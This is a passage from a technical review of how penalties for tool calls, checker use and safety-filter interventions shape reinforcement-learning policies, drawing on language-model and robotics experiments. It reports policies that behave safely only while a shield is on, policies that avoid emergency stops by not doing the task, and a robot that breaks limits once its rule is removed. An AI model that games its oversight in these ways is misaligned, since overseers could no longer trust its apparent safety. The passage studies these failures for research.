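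On three of the four test sets, the policy searched more on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right, as expected if it searched more on harder questions. On MuSiQue, where its scores were lowest, it searched slightly less on the questions it got wrong (1.26 against 1.34). Lan and colleagues suggest that the policy stops searching early when a question is too hard. This avoids wasted searches if the policy could not have answered the question anyway, but the same pattern would appear if the penalty had discouraged searches the policy needed.

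### A checker that the policy may consult

The helper in *LocalAgent* is a real checker. The policy, Qwen3-VL-4B, is a four-billion-parameter model that decides whether photographs show the same physical object. If a detail looks suspicious, the policy can mark the region in two images. Two matching programs compare the regions, one by appearance and the other by geometry, and return similarity scores. The policy reads the scores and makes the final decision.

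The researchers labeled training items by whether the model needed the checker, and did not set a single penalty for all calls. Before training, they had the original model answer each item alone and then again with the checker's output. An item did not need the checker if the model was right alone, and needed it if the model was right only with the output. They also marked some items of both kinds as uncertain, so that the policy would not treat the labels as strict rules. The labels are a rough estimate of the accuracy gain for each item, which is the quantity in the break-even condition.

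During training, a call earns a small extra reward on an item that needs the checker and a small deduction on one that doesn't. If the final answer is wrong, the rewards for calls and format together can add at most 0.06 or subtract at most 0.12. These limits stop the policy from collecting rewards for well-chosen calls while getting the answers wrong. Accuracy was 80.7% with these limits, 79.5% when calls and format had no effect on the reward for wrong answers, and 77.1% with limits nearly twice as wide.

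The trained policy called the checker on 12.13% of items and reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for a policy trained on the same data without a checker. When the researchers left out the labels showing where help was useful, the policy called the checker on 30.68% of items and reached 79.4% accuracy. Including the labels therefore cut calls by more than half without reducing accuracy.

The policy also called more often on items the original model had got wrong. When comparing two photographs, it called on 11.3% of these harder items and 6.8% of the easier ones. When counting how many of three candidates matched, it called on 22.6% of the harder items and 13.7% of the easier ones.

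This difference is modest, and it means that the policy left most hard items unchecked. The original model got about 23% of the two-photograph items wrong, so the policy's calls on those items cover only 2.6% of all items in the task. The policy's accuracy on this task was almost 11 points higher than the original model's. Even if every one of those calls had corrected an error, they would account for less than a quarter of the gain, so most of it came from items that the policy judged by itself.

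On TWIN-Eval, a test built from product photographs like those in the training data, the policy's accuracy fell from 82.9% before training to 74.5% after. The researchers examined 1,000 of these items more closely. On difficult cases like those emphasized in training, the policy called the checker 43.8% of the time and beat the original model by 8.8 points. On the others, it called the checker 17.9% of the time and did almost 20 points worse than the original model. Part of the overall loss is unrelated to the checker, since the policy trained without one also dropped, to 76.5%. Still, the policy lost too much accuracy on the easier cases to conclude that it no longer needs the checker.

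### Penalties that come too early or too strongly

Chen and colleagues warn that a strong penalty early in training can make a policy avoid tools before it has learned when they help. They raise this as a criticism of OTC but do not test it directly. The best evidence for it comes from *Translate-R1*, where a flat penalty applied from the first step kept the policy from ever starting to translate questions in low-resource languages.

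That experiment does not separate the effect of the fee's timing from that of its strength, because the researchers did not add the same fee later in training. In their run with free calls, use first rose fastest in the low-resource languages, where translation helped most, then spread to nearly everything. This suggests that a fee introduced between these two stages might have kept the useful calls and prevented the rest.

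The strength of the penalty also matters, at least for penalties that take accuracy into account. Chen and colleagues found that a moderate penalty improved accuracy while a very strong one reduced it. Strength made little difference for about the first 25 steps, because their penalty is weak on problems that the policy mostly gets wrong. Without the penalty, searches on HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question, and the F1 score dropped from 54.1 to 51.2.

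*Act Wisely* found a similar optimum for its penalty, which compares tool use only among correct answers. Accuracy on all five test sets was highest with a penalty weight of 0.15 and lower at 0.20. On four of the five, a weight of 0.20 was still better than no penalty.

The threshold itself works well when someone applies it directly. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, decide how many tools to give an agent before it begins a task. Another program ranks the tools by relevance, and a small model moves down the list and decides where to stop. The payoff is 1 if the chosen tools include everything the task requires, minus a price for each tool. For the choice between stopping now and adding just one more tool, they prove that adding it is better when

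$$\frac{V_{t+1}-V_t}{c_j}\ge\lambda$$

Here V_t is the expected value of the first t tools, c_j is the cost of the next one and λ is the price per unit of cost. This is the break-even condition again, with the gain divided by the cost.

Feng and colleagues train the stopping rule on past tasks for which they know the required tools, so they can calculate the payoff of every stopping point. They compare stopping with the best continuation, which may add several tools, so the rule can accept tools that are useful only in combination. A step-by-step threshold would reject these one at a time. The training also gives more weight to mistakes that lose more payoff. In simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, the rule gave the agent an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, with about the same success.

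The stopping rule can learn the value of a tool that no agent ever tried, because the records contain that information. A reinforcement learning policy has to learn the value from its own calls, so it never does if the penalty discourages those calls first.

### Differences between inputs and changes over time

The reversal that Sun and colleagues predict happens as a policy gets better at a problem, but most of the evidence here compares different inputs at the end of training. A policy that uses a translation tool for Hausa but reads French unaided calls more where it needs more help. This skill is useful, and it shows that a policy can call selectively even when each call is penalized. But it does not show that the same policy would stop using the tool for Hausa if it learned to read the language.

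*Translate-R1* could hardly have shown this, because its policies did not learn to read the languages they were bad at. In the run without a translator, accuracy on low-resource mathematics rose only from 26.2% to 28.0%, while policies with a translator and no fee reached 62.8%. The gap stayed large, so the policies still had an incentive to translate. Unaided accuracy on low-resource instruction following rose considerably, from 47.3% to 65.0%, but the policies made almost no calls on that task in the first place.

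Falling call counts during training are also weak evidence that a policy is getting better at working alone, because it can drop useless calls without improving. The high-resource results in *Translate-R1* look like an example. Wang and colleagues argue that cutting calls develops a model's own reasoning, and they cite a case study in which the trained model answered from its own knowledge. But the model may have had that knowledge before training. Testing it without its search engine, both before and after training, would be more convincing.

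In several of the more successful methods, including the gate in *Translate-R1*, the penalty also grows as the policy gets more answers right, so any decline in calls as the policy improves coincides with a larger penalty. Sun and colleagues make the stronger claim that a fixed penalty is enough because help becomes less valuable. To test this, researchers would have to keep both the penalty and the problems fixed, save copies of the policy during training, and measure each copy with and without help, as Ma and colleagues did for their image tool. If the claim is right, calls on a problem should begin to disappear at about the point where the accuracy gain from help on that problem drops below the penalty.

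## Experiments in which agents are penalised when a safety filter overrides them

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have often tested the same policy with and without a safety filter. The filter, also called a shield, inspects each action the policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one before it takes effect. If a car's policy steers towards a wall, the filter turns the wheel the other way. Aerospace engineers call this run time assurance, and *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compares four versions of it with training that used none, across 880 trained agents. Many designers deduct reward for each replacement, which makes this the oldest setting for an intervention penalty. The policy's dependence on the filter is easy to measure by switching the filter off and counting the accidents.

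### Who gets credit for a blocked action

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training. They start from a rough model of how the environment can respond and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always hold. They then compute which actions could make a violation unavoidable in the worst case. In one example, a hot-water tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 liters flow in each second while the valve is open, and the controller must hold each valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Assuming the worst possible inflow and outflow, the resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 liters, since the level could rise by another 6 liters before the valve could close.

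A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, so the policy never proposes an unsafe action and there is nothing to penalize. A shield can also act after the policy chooses, replacing the action if it is unsafe.

When a shield replaces an action, the trainer must decide what reward to assign to the action the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes turning left, the shield turns the car right, and the car earns a reward of 1. That reward counts towards turning right. For turning left, Alshiekh and colleagues offer two options. The trainer can assign a punishment, so the policy learns without crashing that turning left is unsafe there, or it can assign the same reward of 1, which makes turning left look as good as turning right.

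With the second option, the policy has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues say it must also stay on with the first option, because the punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. They did not run a shielded policy without its shield to see how often this matters.

One set of experiments suggests that penalising an agent when a safety filter overrides it can make its policy worse at the task. In one grid world, a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. In some versions, the robot submitted a ranked list of three actions and the filter executed the first safe one. Only the version with ranked lists and no penalty found the best path.

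### Removing the shield in a game of Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) ran the missing test on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own color first or by cutting off the other snake. While the policy's snake moves along a corridor, a program looks several moves ahead and calculates the collision risk of each exit from the next crossing. The shield then blocks any exit whose risk exceeds a threshold.

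An ordinary shield only removes those exits from the policy's options. An "informed" shield also gives the policy a reward of −100 for each blocked exit, the same penalty as for losing the game. Unlike the intervention penalties discussed so far, this one applies to every blocked exit at a crossing, whether or not the policy would have chosen it. It marks those exits as bad without reducing the reward for the exit the snake takes.

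The researchers trained four policies, each in a different way, with rewards that encouraged them to take risks and cut off their opponent. They then tested each policy for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without one.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Gain from shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalty, 1% risk threshold | 698 | 906 | 208 |
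| Shield, −100 per blocked exit, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Shield, −100 per blocked exit, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four policies performed within two percentage points of one another, so testing only with the shield on would not have revealed the dependence. With the shield off, the policy trained behind an unpenalized shield won 698 games, compared with 870 for the policy trained without a shield. Adding the penalty recovered 78 of those 172 lost wins. A second agent, whose rewards favored collecting apples and avoiding the opponent, showed the same pattern. The researchers seem to have tested only one trained policy per setting, so some of the differences could come from chance in training, but the 172-game gap is large.

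Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too long before the potential crash. An unshielded snake that crashes gets its negative reward for the move that caused the crash. The shield blocks an exit several moves earlier, when a crash is only possible, which may make it harder for the policy to learn why the exit is dangerous.

The flat penalty probably made this worse. At the 1% threshold, an exit with a 2% risk of collision and an exit with a certain collision both receive −100. At the 50% threshold, an exit with a 40% risk receives no penalty. The shield also keeps the snake out of dangerous positions, so the policy gets little practice at escaping from them, which is a form of lock-in.

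They conclude that an agent trained behind a shield also needs one after training.

### A penalty for the size of the correction

A strong enough penalty can prevent most of the loss in performance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The drone earned up to 1 point at each of 250 control steps, depending on how close it was to the path. Its position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so it could not follow the path perfectly without breaking them. Their filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change that would keep the drone within its limits.

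In these experiments, agents trained without the safety filter incurred a flat penalty at each step on which they broke a limit, while agents trained with it incurred a penalty equal to a weight times the squared size of each correction. Because the flat and scaled penalties applied to different events, the comparison can't isolate the effect of scaling the penalty. The table gives the return (total reward before penalties), averaged over five training runs.

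| Training | Penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter | 0.01 per violation | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter | 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter | 1 per violation | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter | 0.1 × squared correction | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter | 1 × squared correction | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter | 10 × squared correction | 210.7 | 210.7 |
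| Filter | 100 × squared correction | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A penalty weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter on, but removing the filter cut that return by 85%. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, and the return with the filter on was 1.6% below the best. A designer who chose the weight by testing with the filter on would have picked one of the two policies that depended most on the filter.

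At a weight of 10, returns varied much more without the filter than with it, with a standard deviation of 50 points compared with 14, so some unfiltered flights still went badly. At a weight of 100, the standard deviation without the filter was 19 points, but the average return was lower.

Low weights may have failed because squaring makes the penalty for small corrections very small. With a weight of 1, a correction of size 0.1 reduces the reward by only 0.01 at a step that can earn 1 point. Once the filter is removed, the small errors it used to correct can accumulate until the drone loses control.

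Independence in this table means flying close to the path and does not measure safety. Every policy broke some limits when the researchers removed the filter, although higher penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the filter even after training with a penalty.

### Ending the attempt at the first intervention

The drone's policy continues to earn reward after a correction. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) remove that benefit in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. When their method, SAILR, intervenes, a backup policy takes over and brings the robot to safety. The policy in training receives a reward of −1, and the attempt ends for training purposes.

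In the earlier example of a deliberately weak step, this rule would cut the policy's reward from 0.78 to −0.02, so the policy could no longer gain by relying on the checker.

SAILR estimates the probability of an accident if the robot takes the proposed action and the backup takes over afterwards, and the probability if the backup takes over immediately. The backup intervenes when the first estimate exceeds the second by more than a set margin. If the backup can no longer prevent an accident, the two estimates are about equal, so the policy remains in control.

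Wagener and colleagues proved a limit on how dangerous the policy can be when it runs alone. In the notation used here, their result is

$$P_{accident}^{alone}\;\le\;P_{accident}^{filtered}+\frac{g}{\lambda_{pen}}$$

The accident probabilities with and without the filter both give less weight to later accidents. The shortfall g is how far the policy's expected training reward, including penalties, falls below the best possible. If the policy has a 1% chance of an accident with the filter, the shortfall is 0.05 and the penalty is 1, then it has at most a 6% chance without the filter. With a penalty of 0.1, that limit rises to 51%.

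The guarantee is demanding in practice. If the robot can earn 1 point per step and each step counts 1% less than the one before, total reward can reach 100. A shortfall of 0.05 from the best possible policy would then be only 0.05% of that maximum.

Any penalty above zero is enough to make a perfectly trained policy avoid every intervention, provided that each action the rule blocks has an unblocked alternative in the same situation. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions with this property "partial". Task rewards are never negative, so a policy that always has an unblocked alternative gains nothing by triggering an intervention, which would bring a penalty and end all further reward.

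Without this property, the policy may earn more by entering a dead end, where the rule blocks every action. Suppose a risky route earns 5 points before it reaches a dead end, while the safe route earns 3. With a penalty of 1, the risky route is worth 4, so the best policy takes it. When the same policy runs without the rule, nothing stops it at the end of the route.

This probably happened when Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, to move fast while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple rule predicted that part's height after the next action and intervened if the part would be too near the limit. The robot never broke the limit during training, but it consistently did so when it ran without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think the rule was not partial, because a robot that is moving quickly may have no acceptable action left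 by the time a one-step prediction detects the problem. Policies trained with a rule that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe without it. The researchers repeated each setup eight times.

### What emergency stops leave unsaid

A policy that never triggers an intervention may still be bad at its task. The agents above also earned reward for the task, but a person supervising a robot may provide only an emergency stop, which indicates that something is wrong but not what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies training in which the policy receives −1 for each stop and no other reward.

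A policy can be described by how often it encounters each situation and takes each action there. The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions. The average rate of stops is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the policies with the fewest stops all lie on one face. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, that face is a single point, and avoiding stops fully determines the policy. The face contains many policies, including useless ones, if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one situation.

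Pronovost and colleagues call this the informativeness of the interventions. They measure it by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies on the face. When the difference is small, any policy that avoids stops does the task well.

In a simulated moon landing, descending too quickly near the ground triggered a stop. RLIF, an earlier method that trains a policy only to avoid stops, taught the lander to stay away from the ground. Like the simulated car that never left its starting point, the lander avoided interventions by not doing the task.

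Their own method, RIFT, adds a prior policy π₀, usually one trained on demonstrations, that has some skill at the task but still makes serious mistakes. At each step the reward becomes

$$-\text{stop}-\omega\,D_{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0\big)$$

Here "stop" is 1 if the supervisor stops the robot and 0 otherwise, D_KL measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and ω is a small weight. Training favors policies that avoid stops and, among those, the ones most like the prior. The lander trained this way avoided stops and landed. It also did well when the stops came several steps late, a delay that worsened RLIF's performance.

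The prior has to contain knowledge that the stops don't supply. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by training a prior only to avoid stops. That prior succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it. All the supervisors were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real people, whose stops may be less consistent.

The version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath includes a similar term that discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. When a language model is trained to avoid a checker's flags, this term could help preserve useful skills that the flags don't measure. It could also preserve a habit of relying on help if the reference model already has one.

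### Whether filters reduce performance

Safety filters do not necessarily make agents worse at their task, at least while the filters remain on. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. Agents with a safety filter, called a shield, earned high rewards early and rarely fell. Agents without one eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling throughout training. In a second task, agents had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shielded agents learned this quickly, while the unshielded ones never learned to avoid the opponent and earned little reward. These results are averages over five runs in small, simple environments, and the researchers had an accurate model of each environment to build the shield from.

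A filter can also allow a strategy that would be too dangerous without it. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses a control signal and how long to wait before the next one. Without the filter, the policy needed between 1.27 and 1.84 times as many control steps per episode. The filter lets the policy wait longer because it can correct the policy when a long wait would be unsafe. A designer who wants few control signals may welcome this dependence.

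The risk threshold also affects reward. In Snake, the conservative agent earned slightly less reward during training with a 1% threshold than with 50%, because the stricter shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a small risk and gave its opponent time to win. Wagener and colleagues' analysis also implies that a stricter filter can reduce reward. Their upper bound on the reward lost through training with interventions is proportional to how often the best policy would trigger one, so a filter that blocks only actions the best policy would never take causes no such loss.

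### From blocked actions to wrong answers

The break-even condition compares the penalty with the accuracy gain ΔP, but a safety filter protects against harm and may not improve the task result at all. A closer equivalent is the total value of the filter to the policy,

$$V_{filter}=\Delta R+H\,\Delta q$$

where ΔR is the change in task reward, H is the reward lost in an accident and Δq is the reduction in the probability of one. V_filter takes the place of λ_acc·ΔP. In Snake, an accident usually ends the game, so preventing it also produces more wins. The drone's basic reward included nothing for staying within the limits, so H was zero. For the drone trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, the filter's value was negative, because adding it lowered the return by 21.9 points. By the break-even condition that drone should work alone even if help is free, although its designer has good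 reason to want the filter.

The designer therefore chooses H. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe a common alternative to fixing H in advance. The designer sets a limit on expected harm, and the training program raises the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is safely below. The same procedure could control how often a language model triggers its checker, but the penalty would fall once the model reached the permitted rate, and so would any pressure to become more independent of the checker.

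Policies should also learn to do without a safety filter more easily than without a checker of reasoning. If the filter changes a steering angle from 12° to 10°, the policy can propose 10° next time, get the same result and avoid the penalty. Any penalty above zero favors this once the policy has learned where the limit is. But a language model that writes 347 × 8 = 2,756 may not be able to produce the correct line, even if it has learned that the checker will reject its answer. Policies still became dependent in the easier case, which is a reason to test language models without their checkers.

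But trainers of language models can let the policy fail, which is often too dangerous with robots. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody, so the policy can make some of its training attempts without the filter and learn from the results. This would address the lack of experience that probably weakened the shielded snakes. It is less suitable for agents that send real payments or delete real files, where a filter prevents harm as it does in robotics.

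Ending the attempt at the first intervention transfers less well. It would remove the reward for being rescued, but it would also remove the corrected attempts that Sun and colleagues hope the policy will learn from. It would also make false rejections much more harmful. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps would cut short 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.
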